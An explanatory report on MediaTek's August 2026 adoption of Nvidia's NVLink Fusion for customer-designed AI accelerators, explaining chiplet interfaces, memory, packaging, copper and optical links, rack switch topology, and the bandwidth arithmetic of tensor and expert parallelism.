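# MediaTek's adoption of Nvidia NVLink Fusion for custom AI accelerators

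## What MediaTek announced, and the terms needed to follow it

On 31 August 2026 MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone chips, said it would adopt NVLink Fusion for the AI chips it designs to order. Through this program Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, opens parts of its data-center technology to processors that other companies design. According to the joint press release from Nvidia (2026), MediaTek will offer NVLink Fusion as a "design foundation" to hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft), other cloud providers, and frontier model developers (companies that train the most capable AI models). A customer could design its own AI processor, have MediaTek turn the design into a chip, and install the chip in racks built on NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary network for joining such processors. *Nvidia invests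 $3.5 billion in MediaTek convertible bonds* (Rooprai, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the deal similarly, though the bond purchase drew more attention than the engineering. The two companies will also keep developing PC chips and automotive platforms together.

### Why companies order their own accelerators

An accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known kind is the graphics processor, or GPU, which Nvidia sells on the open market. An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, is a chip designed for one customer or one kind of task. Nvidia calls an accelerator designed by or for another company an XPU, and this report uses "custom accelerator" to mean the same thing.

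A GPU has to suit thousands of buyers, so it includes circuits that any one of them may hardly use. A company that runs the same few kinds of work at vast scale can divide up the silicon differently. On its developer blog in August 2026, Nvidia listed what competes for area on an accelerator: matrix and vector units, on-chip memory, control logic, and the interfaces to outside memory and to the network. A recommendation system, for instance, spends much of its time looking up entries in enormous tables, so its owner might well give up some matrix units for more memory bandwidth. Buyers also have commercial reasons to want their own chip. The price of a GPU includes Nvidia's profit, and a company with its own chip depends less on one supplier, although it still depends partly on Nvidia if the chip needs Nvidia's network.

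Most of these buyers hire a design house, such as MediaTek, Broadcom or Marvell, to help take a chip from idea to finished product. In this case, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA MediaTek Partnership Deepens With $3.5 Billion Investment*, the customer supplies the processing architecture, and MediaTek handles the physical implementation, packaging and supply chain. Physical implementation means deciding where billions of transistors and the wires between them will go, so that signals arrive on time and the chip stays within its power limit. It ends with the tape-out, when the design house sends the finished layout to a factory. MediaTek owns no chip factory, so a manufacturer such as TSMC, also Taiwanese, makes the silicon. The chip is then packaged and put through "bring-up", its first powered tests.

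A design house also keeps a stock of ready-made circuit designs, called IP (intellectual property), so that customers don't have to design standard parts from scratch. NVLink Fusion adds Nvidia's parts to that stock, but customers don't have to use them. *MediaTek expands from smartphones into AI infrastructure* (Peddie and Maher, 2026) describes two routes to a MediaTek accelerator. One uses NVLink Fusion and its qualified connecting parts. In the other, MediaTek takes responsibility for the complete architecture, from the compute units and memory interfaces to tape-out and bring-up.

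### Why one model needs many accelerators

A large model does not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fills 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If each accelerator has 250 gigabytes of fast memory, a realistic round figure, it takes four just to hold the model, with no room left for users' conversations.

Generating text faster requires more accelerators. Suppose the accelerators have to read all the model's parameters to produce each token (a word or a piece of one), and each can read its memory at 8 terabytes per second. Four accelerators working in parallel then need about 31 milliseconds per token, which limits a user to about 32 tokens a second. If the same model is spread over 72 accelerators, each has only 14 gigabytes to read, which takes under 2 milliseconds. But the 72 accelerators also have to exchange intermediate results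 many times for every token, because each layer works on the output of the layer before, and a slow exchange would cancel the gain in speed.

Many of the largest models use a "mixture of experts", which means they contain many specialized sub-networks and send each token through only a few. This reduces how much of the model must be read for each token but increases traffic between chips. Nvidia explains that the experts sit on different chips, so the network must carry each token's intermediate values to the right experts and keep the whole rack synchronized.

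How much this matters in practice is harder to say, because the best available evidence comes from Nvidia. Its blog post of 24 August 2026, *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory*, charts two systems running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GB300 NVL72, in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs, delivered more than ten times as many tokens per GPU as B300, which lacks the 72-GPU network. That ratio applies to the middle of the chart, where each user receives 70 to 100 tokens a second. The result covers one model at one range of speeds on Nvidia GPUs, so it shows the value of a large, fast network but not how much an XPU would gain from one.

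Engineers call this a scale-up network. Within it, one accelerator can read or write another's memory without going through ordinary network software, and the group works as one machine. For example, the 72 processors in an NVL72 rack can jointly hold a single copy of a model. NVLink is Nvidia's scale-up network, and the accelerators it connects form an NVLink domain.

A scale-out network joins such groups into a larger cluster, usually over Ethernet or InfiniBand. In its commentary on the deal, IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* describes Ethernet as carrying traffic between racks and clusters. In training, for example, several racks may each hold a full copy of the model, process different data, and exchange results at the end of every step.

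When Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion in May 2025, NVLink was about nine times as fast as the company's scale-out equipment on a like-for-like basis. Nvidia (2025) put NVLink at the time at 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, and its scale-out equipment at up to 800 gigabits per second, which is 0.1 terabytes per second at eight bits to the byte. Those figures give a ratio of 18 to 1 because the NVLink figure adds up both directions of traffic, while network equipment makers normally count one.

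### The parts inside the package

An accelerator that looks like one chip is usually several pieces of silicon, called dies, in a single package. A chiplet is a small die made separately and then joined to others in the package. For example, a customer could have its compute die made on TSMC's newest process and package it with a finished networking chiplet from another company.

A SerDes (serializer/deserializer) is the circuit that sends data off the chip over a wire or an optical fiber. Inside the chip, data travels along many slow parallel wires. The SerDes combines the data into one fast stream, and a matching circuit at the far end splits it up again. For example, 64 internal wires at about 3 gigabits per second each become a single 200-gigabit-per-second link.

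High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the compute die. The 250 gigabytes in the example above would be HBM, holding the model's parameters and a running record of each user's conversation. The bottom die of the stack, called the base die, connects the memory to the accelerator.

The wiring on a circuit board is too coarse to connect dies and memory stacks this way. Advanced packaging places them close together and joins them with much finer connections. In TSMC's CoWoS, the compute dies and the HBM sit side by side on a thin layer that carries thousands of tiny wires between them.

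With these terms the technical core of the announcement becomes readable. Nvidia lists three technologies that go around the customer's own compute silicon:

- The NVLink Fusion chiplet connects the XPU to the NVLink scale-up network, electrically or by light.
- NVLink-C2C is a short-range link between the XPU and a host processor, such as Nvidia's Rosa CPU.
- NVHBM is Nvidia's version of HBM, with the circuit that controls the memory moved off the accelerator and into the base die.

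The customer supplies the compute design and takes much of the rest from Nvidia and MediaTek, which is why Nvidia calls the result "semi-custom".

### What was new in August 2026

MediaTek had been in Nvidia's NVLink Fusion program for fifteen months when the two companies announced that MediaTek "will adopt" the platform. Nvidia introduced NVLink Fusion on 18 May 2025 at the Computex trade show in Taipei and named MediaTek among its first adopters, with Marvell, Alchip, Astera Labs, Synopsys and Cadence. Design services from all six were "available now". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, joined MediaTek's chief executive Rick Tsai on stage that week, and Kamel (2025) reported in *MediaTek Deepens Collaboration With NVIDIA To Power Next-Gen AI Infrastructure* that MediaTek was adopting the technology for custom data-center silicon. MediaTek (2025) told customers that they could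 start designing at once and plan for tape-outs in early 2026.

The verb is the same, so anything new must be in the NVLink Fusion platform itself, which the August release calls "new." The table compares what Nvidia and its partners described in 2025 with the August 2026 offer.

| | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's description | "new silicon" for semi-custom AI infrastructure | a "prebuilt, prequalified and system-prevalidated foundation" for XPUs made of several dies |
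| Link to the host processor | NVLink-C2C | NVLink-C2C |
| Memory | HBM, through the design house and its suppliers | NVHBM, with Nvidia's memory controller |
| Packaging | the design house's contribution | a joint offer of Nvidia and MediaTek |
| Rack | Nvidia's NVL72 design | Nvidia's MGX design, on which the newer NVL72 systems build |

Rack-scale systems were already part of NVLink Fusion in 2025, although the change in Nvidia's language suggests a later move from a connector to a whole rack. The 2025 launch release mentions them. In slides for the Hot Interconnects conference that August, Nvidia (2025) offered XPU designers the NVL72 rack architecture, its software libraries and its supply chain, with NVLink-C2C for the host processor. By March 2026, Marvell (2026), a rival design house announcing a similar deal, was calling NVLink Fusion a "rack-scale platform".

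Memory is the clearest addition to the program. Nvidia added NVHBM on 26 August 2026, five days before the MediaTek news, with Amazon's chip unit Annapurna Labs as the first company to work on it. Packaging is a less clear addition, since design houses supplied it in 2025. Alchip's chief executive, for example, mentioned his company's "proven packaging" in the launch release. In their August 2026 release, Nvidia and MediaTek tell customers to rely on the two companies together for connectivity, memory architecture, packaging, manufacturing and rack technology.

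The release does not define "prevalidated". The word most naturally means that Nvidia and its suppliers have tested the surrounding parts with one another before the customer's chip exists, so the customer only has to prove its own part. This is plausible for the racks, because Nvidia ships its own GPUs in them, but less certain for the memory. Nvidia described the NVHBM base dies on its developer blog as validated with leading memory manufacturers, but wrote in its 26 August announcement that memory partners "will" validate and offer the product. A customer signing up in September 2026 was therefore probably buying, in part, memory whose validation was promised but not yet complete.

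MediaTek shares the platform with other companies. In a September 2026 post about the chip start-up d-Matrix, Nvidia listed 16 partners, including three other companies that design chips to order (Marvell, Alchip and GUC). Intel was also on the list, although RTTNews had counted it, Broadcom and AMD among the Nvidia competitors that stayed out in May 2025. In August 2026, MediaTek gained a fuller set of parts to offer its customers and a closer tie to Nvidia, which supplies those parts.

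### What the release leaves out

The release does not name a data-center customer or a chip, and it gives no tape-out or delivery dates, no prices for Nvidia's parts, and no volumes. It also does not mention the tape-outs that MediaTek had invited customers to plan for early 2026, so a reader cannot tell whether any took place. Peddie and Maher report that MediaTek's first data-center accelerator is due to enter production in the fourth quarter of 2026, but they do not connect it with NVLink Fusion.

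Other companies in the program have been more specific. Amazon has committed to NVLink Fusion starting with a named chip, Trainium4. When the Korean chip company Rebellions joined in November 2026, Nvidia named the processor, the Rebel R200, and the operator that plans to install it, SK Telecom. The comparison is a little unfair to MediaTek because Rebellions was talking about its own product, whereas a design house works on chips for customers, who often prefer to make their own announcements. MediaTek's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has no customer.

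The host processor in the August release is Rosa, but a week earlier Nvidia had described connecting XPUs to Vera, the CPU of its Vera Rubin racks. MediaTek may therefore be targeting a later generation of hardware, which would fit the release's reference to evolving alongside "future NVIDIA architectures".

In a disclaimer, MediaTek says that the release describes a business collaboration and is not a forecast of revenue, earnings or anything else under Taiwanese law, and that it gives no assurance that the work will reach any objective or milestone. Listed companies attach such language to most announcements, and Nvidia's half of the release has a similar passage, so the disclaimer is not a sign that MediaTek privately doubts the project. But some of the risks MediaTek lists are the ones that matter for a custom chip: whether customers accept the designs in time, whether new products can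 be produced in volume, and whether there is factory capacity to make them.

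## How a custom accelerator connects to NVLink

A custom accelerator joins an NVLink domain through the NVLink Fusion chiplet, a small Nvidia die in the same package as the customer's compute die. Nvidia had taped out a version when it launched the program, according to CRN Asia's report on the launch briefing, *Nvidia reveals offering to build semi-custom AI systems with hyperscalers* (2025). Nvidia's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, its Hot Interconnects slides from three months later, gives the fullest public description.

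### Two interfaces on one die

The chiplet connects to the customer's compute die over UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), an open standard for joining dies inside one package. UCIe specifies the physical connection and a link layer that detects damaged data and resends it. The dies sit so close together that UCIe can use many simple wires instead of a few very fast ones.

UCIe carries bits between the two dies but doesn't define what they mean, so the dies also need a common message format. Nvidia calls its format "CHI-like". CHI, the Coherent Hub Interface, is Arm's protocol for messages among a chip's processor cores, caches and memory. A CHI read request, for example, carries an address and an identifying number, which the reply repeats so that the requester can match the two. Arm also publishes CHI C2C, a version for traffic between chips, and Nvidia uses CHI C2C's method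 of packing messages to send them over UCIe. But Nvidia has optimized its protocol for NVLink, so a design team that already has a standard CHI port will probably need to modify it.

The NVLink ports and their SerDes are on the other side. In the slides, a block labeled "CHI -> NVL Shim" sits between the two interfaces and translates messages from one format to the other. Everything specific to NVLink therefore stays on Nvidia's die, so the customer's engineers have to produce correct CHI-like messages but don't have to know how NVLink encodes data or recovers from errors.

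Since then, Nvidia has changed the NVLink side more visibly than the customer's side. The slides described racks in which each accelerator had 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. In December 2025, when it announced that Amazon's Trainium4 would use NVLink, Nvidia offered the sixth generation, with 3.6 terabytes per second for each of up to 72 accelerators. Nvidia's current product page repeats that figure, but a September 2026 Nvidia post about d-Matrix gives 3 terabytes per second for the same generation without explaining the difference. The calculations below use 3.6 terabytes per second, which is 1.8 in each direction.

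There is less new information about the inner interface. In August 2026 Nvidia wrote only that the chiplet "bridges custom XPUs and the NVLink fabric", so the 2025 slides are still the source for details of the protocol.

### A read from another accelerator's memory

Suppose accelerator A needs 128 bytes stored in the HBM of accelerator B, elsewhere in the rack. The sequence below follows from the slides, which show the blocks and how they connect.

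1. A processing element, one of the many compute cores on A's die, issues a read for an address. A DMA engine, a circuit that copies data without occupying the cores, can do the same. Software has already assigned that address range to B's memory.
2. A's on-chip network, the wiring that links the cores to memory and to the edge of the die, carries the request toward the chiplet instead of to A's own HBM.
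3. Interface logic on the compute die packs the request into a CHI-like packet and sends it over UCIe.
4. A's chiplet translates the packet into NVLink's format, and a SerDes sends it out of the package.
5. An NVLink switch forwards the request to B.
6. B's chiplet translates it back into the CHI-like format and passes it over UCIe to B's compute die.
7. B's on-chip network takes the request to the memory controller, which reads the 128 bytes from HBM.
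8. The data travels back through B's chiplet, a switch and A's chiplet to the core or engine that asked for it.

The round trip includes four UCIe crossings and four translations. An Nvidia GPU needs none of these because its NVLink ports are part of its own silicon, so a custom accelerator's requests take a slightly longer path. On its developer blog, Nvidia promises adopters "the same level of access to NVLink capabilities" as it has. That may well be true, at least of the functions on offer.

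Writes follow the same route, except that the data goes out with the request. An atomic operation reads a value, changes it and stores the result as one indivisible step at the memory that holds it. If two accelerators each add 1 to a shared counter at 7, atomic operations guarantee that it ends at 9. With ordinary reads and writes, both could read 7 and write back 8. The chiplet also supports reductions, which combine partial results from many accelerators, for example by adding them. The NVLink switches can do some of that arithmetic as the data passes through them.

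The slides do not list cache coherence among these operations. In a coherent system, hardware prevents a processor from using an old copy of data that another has changed. Arm's CHI protocol exists largely for that purpose, but that does not mean the chiplet provides coherence across the rack. Unless Nvidia says otherwise, it is safer to assume that the customer's software must decide when a copy of remote data is out of date.

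### Bulk copies or direct access

Nvidia lets the customer decide which parts of the accelerator can reach remote memory. Designers can expose it only to the DMA engines or build access more deeply into the processing elements.

The DMA route takes less design work because only a few engines have to handle remote addresses. The processing elements continue to read only local memory, whose timing the designers know well. This route is slower, though, because software has to describe each copy, start the engine and wait for a signal that the data has arrived, and a processing element then has to fetch the data from local memory.

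The delay in starting a copy matters more for small transfers. If starting a copy takes 1 microsecond, an assumed round figure, it adds less than 2% to the time needed to move a 100-megabyte block, which takes about 56 microseconds at 1.8 terabytes per second. In a mixture-of-experts model, the intermediate values for one token might fill only 7 kilobytes. Moving them takes 4 nanoseconds, so starting the copy takes 250 times as long as the transfer. Software can hide much of this delay by grouping tokens or starting copies early, but grouping makes the first token in each group wait for the last.

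With direct access, a processing element reads the remote address itself, which removes most of the start-up overhead but makes the hardware harder to design. If a remote read takes 1 microsecond from request to reply (again an assumption), sustaining 1.8 terabytes per second of incoming data requires 1.8 megabytes in transit at all times. With 128-byte reads, that is about 14,000 outstanding requests. The processing elements need circuits to track these requests and other work to do while they wait. The designers must also decide what happens to a core when the accelerator it is reading from fails mid-read, and test that case along with thousands of others.

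A company that mainly trains models, where data exchanges are large and predictable, could reasonably choose DMA alone. A company that sells fast responses from mixture-of-experts models has more reason to include direct access. A design can also use both, with DMA for large blocks and direct access for short messages such as "the data is ready".

### Why Nvidia supplies a finished die

The usual alternative is to license a circuit design and place it on the compute die. Amazon did this for Trainium3, the predecessor of Trainium4. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Amazon licensed the chip's SerDes from Synopsys, which sells ready-made circuit designs. Those SerDes follow PCIe, a widely used standard for connecting chips, so Amazon could license them on the open market.

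A fast SerDes is hard to move from one chip to another because much of it is analog circuitry, which engineers tune to a particular manufacturing process and which shrinks less than digital logic when the process improves. If Nvidia licensed its 400-gigabit SerDes as a circuit, it would have to redesign and retest the circuit for every process its customers chose. A chiplet can use the same SerDes die for customers whose compute dies use TSMC's newest process and for those who use an older one.

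The separation should also make it easier to keep up with Nvidia's yearly schedule. The roadmap in the slides runs from 1.8 terabytes per second in the fifth generation of NVLink to 3.6 in the sixth and 5.4 in the seventh. In principle, a customer could keep its compute die and package it with a newer chiplet, but the die would need spare UCIe connections from the start to carry the extra bandwidth. In advanced packaging, a standard UCIe module has 64 data lanes in each direction, and at 32 gigabits per second per lane it carries 256 gigabytes per second each way. At that speed, the sixth generation's 1.8 terabytes per second each way would need eight modules, and the seventh generation would need eleven. Faster lanes would reduce these numbers, but Nvidia has not said which speed it uses.

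Nvidia has a commercial reason too. ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, says Nvidia licenses only NVLink-C2C, the slower link between chips, as a circuit design and offers full NVLink only inside the chiplet. It concludes that Nvidia is trying to place itself at the center of scale-up networking rather than really open NVLink. The hardware is consistent with that conclusion, because a customer who buys the chiplet never receives the design of its NVLink ports and so cannot build a compatible switch or give the design to someone who might. Nvidia can then sell both the chiplet and the switches, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* observes.

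ABI Research also reported that Nvidia would allow the chiplet only in systems that pair a custom accelerator with an Nvidia CPU. Nvidia seems to have loosened this condition, since it announced in December 2025 that Amazon would use its own Graviton CPUs in the Trainium4 program.

### What the extra die costs

The slides promise "low latency, area and power overhead" for the chiplet but give no figures. In its later d-Matrix post, Nvidia claims three times lower latency between XPUs than off-the-shelf Ethernet and ten times the packet rate. Those ratios compare complete networks and do not isolate the chiplet's share. Nvidia also doesn't name the Ethernet product or give a latency in nanoseconds. The area and power percentages in its August 2026 blog post are for its custom memory, NVHBM, not the chiplet.

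An accelerator that sends and receives a combined 3.6 terabytes per second moves 28.8 trillion bits across UCIe each second. Short links of this kind use roughly half a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit, so the transfer would take about 14 watts. That is less than 1% of the power drawn by a 2,000-watt accelerator, the figure Nvidia uses in its own examples. The SerDes use much more power, but any other scale-up network would also need them.

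The UCIe standard targets a latency of about 2 nanoseconds per crossing, so the four crossings in a remote read should add about 8 nanoseconds, which is small compared with a round trip of several hundred nanoseconds or more. The delay from the four translations is harder to estimate. At 5 nanoseconds each, they would add only 20, but at 50 each they would add 200 and make direct access from the processing elements less attractive.

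Manufacturing equipment cannot print a single die much larger than about 850 square millimeters, and designers of large accelerators often use nearly all of that area. Moving the SerDes to a chiplet frees space on the compute die, although the UCIe interface uses some of it. But the package gets bigger, and the chiplet needs a place along an edge of the compute die where HBM stacks could otherwise go.

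Adding a die also adds an assembly step that can fail. If joining one more die succeeds 99 times in 100, the manufacturer loses one package in every hundred to that step. Each loss is expensive because the package may also contain good compute dies and memory. Patel and colleagues expect Trainium4, for example, to carry eight stacks of HBM.

In December 2025 they also forecast that the NVLink version of Trainium4 would come well after Nvidia's own systems of the same generation, because the chiplet adds integration and validation work and because most of the Nvidia engineers with the right skills would be busy with Nvidia's products. The first reason also applies to MediaTek's customers, because someone has to test the customer's die and Nvidia's die together, however thoroughly Nvidia has tested its own.

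For Trainium3, Amazon chose a design from Alchip that kept the input and output circuits on the compute die over one from Marvell that put them on a separate chiplet. Patel and colleagues attribute Marvell's loss to its slow and troubled work on Trainium2, so the case is weak evidence against chiplets. It still shows that a large customer may keep these circuits on the compute die when it can license them, which is not possible with NVLink.

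### Copper or light

The 2025 slides describe a "fully copper domain", in which copper cables connect all 72 accelerators to the switches within one rack. The optical option came with the August 2026 release. Nvidia does not say there whether it is a different die or the same die with an optical part beside it.

Signals in copper weaken with distance. Engineers measure this loss in decibels, and every 10 decibels reduce the signal's power to a tenth. A tutorial at the chip-design conference Hot Chips (2025) gives a loss of 0.19 to 0.34 decibels per inch for copper cable and 1.27 for a circuit board, at about 200 gigabits per second. It uses 1.25 meters, or 49 inches, as a typical height to cover inside a rack. Over that distance, a cable loses 9 to 17 decibels, which leaves between 12% and 2% of the signal's power. A circuit board would lose 62 decibels and leave less than a millionth. This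 is why these racks contain thick bundles of cable, and why simple copper cables don't reach far beyond a single rack.

Nvidia's sixth-generation SerDes sends 200 gigabits per second in each direction at the same time over a single pair of wires. Each end subtracts its own outgoing signal from what it measures, which leaves the incoming signal. An accelerator therefore needs 72 pairs to carry 1.8 terabytes per second each way, instead of the 144 it would need with separate pairs for sending and receiving. Across a rack of 72 accelerators, this saves 5,184 pairs. Patel and colleagues think the method already pushes copper close to its practical limit.

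With photonics, an optical engine turns the electrical signal into light after a very short distance, and a fiber carries it the rest of the way. The engine can sit inside the package (co-packaged optics) or close by on the board (near-packaged optics). Lightmatter, which sells such parts, claims a reach from one meter to a kilometer without changing the accelerator's architecture. The vendor's claim deserves some caution, but fiber's advantage over copper at such distances is undisputed. The drawbacks are that photonics requires lasers and delicate fiber connections, and its parts are harder to replace when they fail.

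Copper is probably still the sensible choice for a group of 72 accelerators in one rack, because it is cheaper and simpler. The case for optical links depends on larger domains. Nvidia's product page mentions future domains of up to 1,152 accelerators, which would fill 16 racks of the present size. Copper can cover some of the distance between racks. Patel and colleagues expect Trainium4 to connect accelerators in neighboring racks with active copper cables, which have signal-restoring chips in their plugs. Nvidia's own plans lean toward optics, however. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) describes a series of optical scale-up switches that would raise a rack's bandwidth from about 130 terabytes per second to more than 1,000.

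An optical accelerator needs a switch with matching optics at the other end of the fiber. Nvidia uses the same optical hardware across its switch families, according to Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026), so other suppliers have only one design to match. Semiconductor Today's *Ayar Labs joins NVIDIA NVLink Fusion ecosystem* (2026) reported in June that Ayar Labs is making its products optically and electrically compatible with Nvidia's. Lightmatter joined the program the same week to supply optics for links between custom processors and Nvidia's switches, according to Mitchell's *Lightmatter joins NVIDIA NVLink Fusion AI ecosystem* (2026). A customer may therefore be able to buy the optics from another supplier, even though the August release mentions only Nvidia's.

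A customer could in principle switch from copper to optical links without changing the compute die, because the UCIe side can stay the same. The package would change substantially, since fibers need a path out of it and optical parts are sensitive to heat. It may also change more than once. In October 2026, Nvidia showed a prototype that moves the optical engine onto the interposer, the layer of silicon that carries the compute dies. Rojas (2026), in *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers*, reports that Nvidia intends it for systems after 2028.

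### Changing to another network later

Nvidia argues on its developer blog that UCIe, as an open standard, gives customers "the flexibility to choose other options" on current or future platforms. No one can replace a chiplet in a finished package, so this flexibility can only apply to the next version of a chip. The table shows what a customer could keep in that version.

| Part of the design | On leaving NVLink |
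|---|---|
| Processing elements, on-chip network, HBM | Can stay |
| UCIe wires and link layer | Can stay, if the new chiplet has the same width, speed and position |
| CHI-like protocol | The new chiplet must accept it, or the compute die must change |
| Package | New layout and new tests |
| Cables and switches | Replacement |
| Communication software | New drivers and fresh tuning |

The claim is true of the UCIe connection, but whether the compute die can work with a chiplet for another network depends on the protocol. UCIe defines standard ways to carry PCIe and a related protocol, CXL, and it also lets companies carry their own formats, which is evidently what Nvidia does. A chiplet for another network would therefore have to process messages that Nvidia has adapted to NVLink. A cautious customer could build a second protocol into the compute die from the start, which would take some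 die area and more testing, but it would also need a supplier for the other chiplet. Omura (2026), in *"AI Your Way" in Action*, writes that his company, Astera Labs, supports NVLink Fusion alongside PCIe, CXL, Ethernet and UALink, an open standard for scale-up networks. This makes Astera Labs a plausible supplier, although supporting several networks does not mean it has a chiplet that can replace Nvidia's.

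Amazon's Trainium chips are the closest thing to a real test. Patel and colleagues report that Amazon planned to use three kinds of switch over Trainium3's life, beginning with two PCIe models and ending with UALink. For Trainium4, they describe two parallel tracks, one with UALink and one with NVLink, each with its own kind of SerDes. Amazon probably wouldn't need to plan two tracks from the beginning if it could change networks just by fitting a different chiplet at the end.

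It is not clear which track is ahead. 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from Amazon's annual conference, reports that Amazon said on 3 December 2026 that Trainium4 would arrive in the second half of 2027, with up to 1,152 chips in one scale-up domain. That matches the largest domain on Nvidia's roadmap, but Amazon calls the link NeuronLink and says it has twice the bandwidth of Trainium3's. Patel and colleagues put Trainium3 at 1.2 terabytes per second each way, so Trainium4 would have about 2.4 terabytes per second, a third more than the 1.8 of sixth-generation NVLink. Amazon could reach that figure with UALink, a later generation of NVLink or more than one Nvidia chiplet per package. The name doesn't show which, because Amazon already uses "NeuronLink" for Trainium3's PCIe-based network.

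## How NVLink switches join the accelerators in a rack

Outside the package, an accelerator's NVLink links all run to switches, never directly to another accelerator. The simplest example is the fifth-generation rack, which Nvidia sells as the GB200 or GB300 NVL72. It has 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips, and each GPU has 18 links, one to every switch. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 trays with four GPUs each and nine more with two switch chips each. In an NVLink Fusion rack, custom accelerators replace the GPUs.

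Suppose accelerator A sends a large block of data to accelerator B. A splits the block evenly across its 18 links, so each switch receives one eighteenth of it and forwards that share over its single link to B. Each share crosses only one switch, wherever A and B are in the rack. Meanwhile, the other 70 accelerators can pair off and do the same without slowing A down. Congestion starts at the destination, when two accelerators send to B at once and have to share its incoming links.

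Direct wiring works only for small groups. Four accelerators with 18 links each could run six links to each neighbor, but then any one pair would have only a third of each accelerator's total bandwidth. In a group of 72, each accelerator would have 71 neighbors, too many to connect directly with 18 links.

### Counting the bandwidth

A fifth-generation link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, so an accelerator's 18 links carry 900 gigabytes per second each way. Nvidia adds the two directions and quotes 1.8 terabytes per second per accelerator. The rack's 72 accelerators therefore total 129.6 terabytes per second, which Nvidia rounds to 130. The rack's 18 switches have the same total bandwidth, since Nvidia rates each 72-port switch at 7.2 terabytes per second.

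That total counts every byte twice, once when it is sent and once when it is received, so the rack can deliver at most about 65 terabytes of data per second. Researchers who measure transfers tend to use the one-way figure. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), a study of one of Nvidia's communication libraries, uses 900 gigabytes per second as the maximum for a B200 GPU.

The sixth generation has twice as many links and switches. Nvidia lists 36 links per GPU, and each of the nine switch trays now holds four chips, so the number of switch chips in the rack again equals the number of links per GPU. The number of wires stays the same because each pair now carries signals in both directions at once. Nvidia says in a technical post on NVLink that the rack has 5,000 cables.

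At the announced 3.6 terabytes per second, the rack total is 259 terabytes per second, which Nvidia rounds to 260. But Nvidia has since lowered both figures. Amir (2026) reported the change on 31 October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, and a Hungarian report from PCWPlus, *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, lists both the old and new numbers.

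| NVLink generation | Links per accelerator | Switch chips per rack | Terabytes per second per accelerator, both directions | Terabytes per second per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 18 | 18 | 1.8 | 130 |
| Sixth, as announced | 36 | 36 | 3.6 | 260 |
| Sixth, current Vera Rubin specification | 36 | 36 | 3.0 | 216 |

The lower figure matches the 3 terabytes per second in Nvidia's September post about d-Matrix, so Nvidia was probably already using it for custom accelerators then. Nvidia's NVLink Fusion page still offers 3.6, however. A customer would be wise to plan for 3 until Nvidia explains the difference, because a custom accelerator uses the same switches and cables as a Rubin GPU.

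### What the accelerators send one another

Tensor parallelism splits each large table of weights across the accelerators. Each accelerator multiplies the same input by its own slice, and the group has to add up the partial results before the next step can start. A typical layer of a language model needs two of these sums. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so it needs 160 sums for every token. At 100 tokens a second, that leaves about 62 microseconds for each sum and the computing that goes with it.

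For a single user, each sum involves only 8,192 two-byte numbers per accelerator, or about 16 kilobytes. Sending that at 900 gigabytes per second takes 18 nanoseconds, so the start-up delay matters more than the bandwidth. The sums are much larger in training because the accelerators process thousands of tokens together. In the tests by Raffi and colleagues, each tensor-parallel sum for the same model involved 33.6 megabytes per GPU.

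Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different accelerators. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe two exchanges in each layer, called dispatch and combine. In dispatch, every accelerator sends its tokens to the experts the model has chosen for them. In combine, the results return to the accelerators the tokens came from. Both are "all-to-all" exchanges, in which any accelerator may have data for any other.

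DeepSeek-R1 gives an idea of the traffic volume. It has 58 layers with experts, and each of these layers sends a token to eight experts. A token is represented as 7,168 numbers, each taking one byte on the way to an expert and two on the way back. A token therefore generates up to 172 kilobytes of traffic per layer and about 10 megabytes over the whole model. An accelerator producing 5,000 tokens a second would send 50 gigabytes per second. That is about 6% of what fifth-generation NVLink can send, but it would fill a 400-gigabit scale-out link. *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) ran its tests on a GB200 NVL72 in which each GPU had a scale-out link of that speed.

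The 6% is an average, so it makes NVLink's bandwidth look more ample than it is. The traffic comes in 116 bursts per token, and the compute units wait for each burst to finish unless the software has other work ready. Faster links shorten the wait even if they are idle most of the time.

### Adding inside the switch

Since their third generation, Nvidia's NVLink switches have been able to do arithmetic themselves, a feature Nvidia calls SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol). To see what it saves, suppose 72 accelerators each hold 1 gigabyte of partial results and all need the total. Combining the results and giving every accelerator the total is called all-reduce.

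Without help from the switches, the accelerators can use a ring. Each divides its gigabyte into 72 blocks and, at every step, sends one block to the next accelerator, which adds its own numbers to it. After 71 steps each accelerator holds one finished block, and another 71 steps carry the finished blocks to every accelerator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that for N devices, each link carries 2(N−1)/N times the data. Here that is 2 × 71/72, or 1.97 gigabytes, which takes 1.10 milliseconds to send at the sixth generation's announced 1.8 terabytes per second each way.

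With SHARP, each accelerator handles one block and requests its sum from the switches. The switches read that block from all 72 memories, add up the copies and return one result. The accelerator then writes the result once, and the switches copy it to every accelerator. Each accelerator sends its gigabyte once, plus one finished block, so the operation takes 0.56 milliseconds if the accelerators receive finished sums while they are still sending raw data. If the software waits for all the adding to finish before it starts distributing the results, the time roughly doubles and the advantage over the ring disappears.

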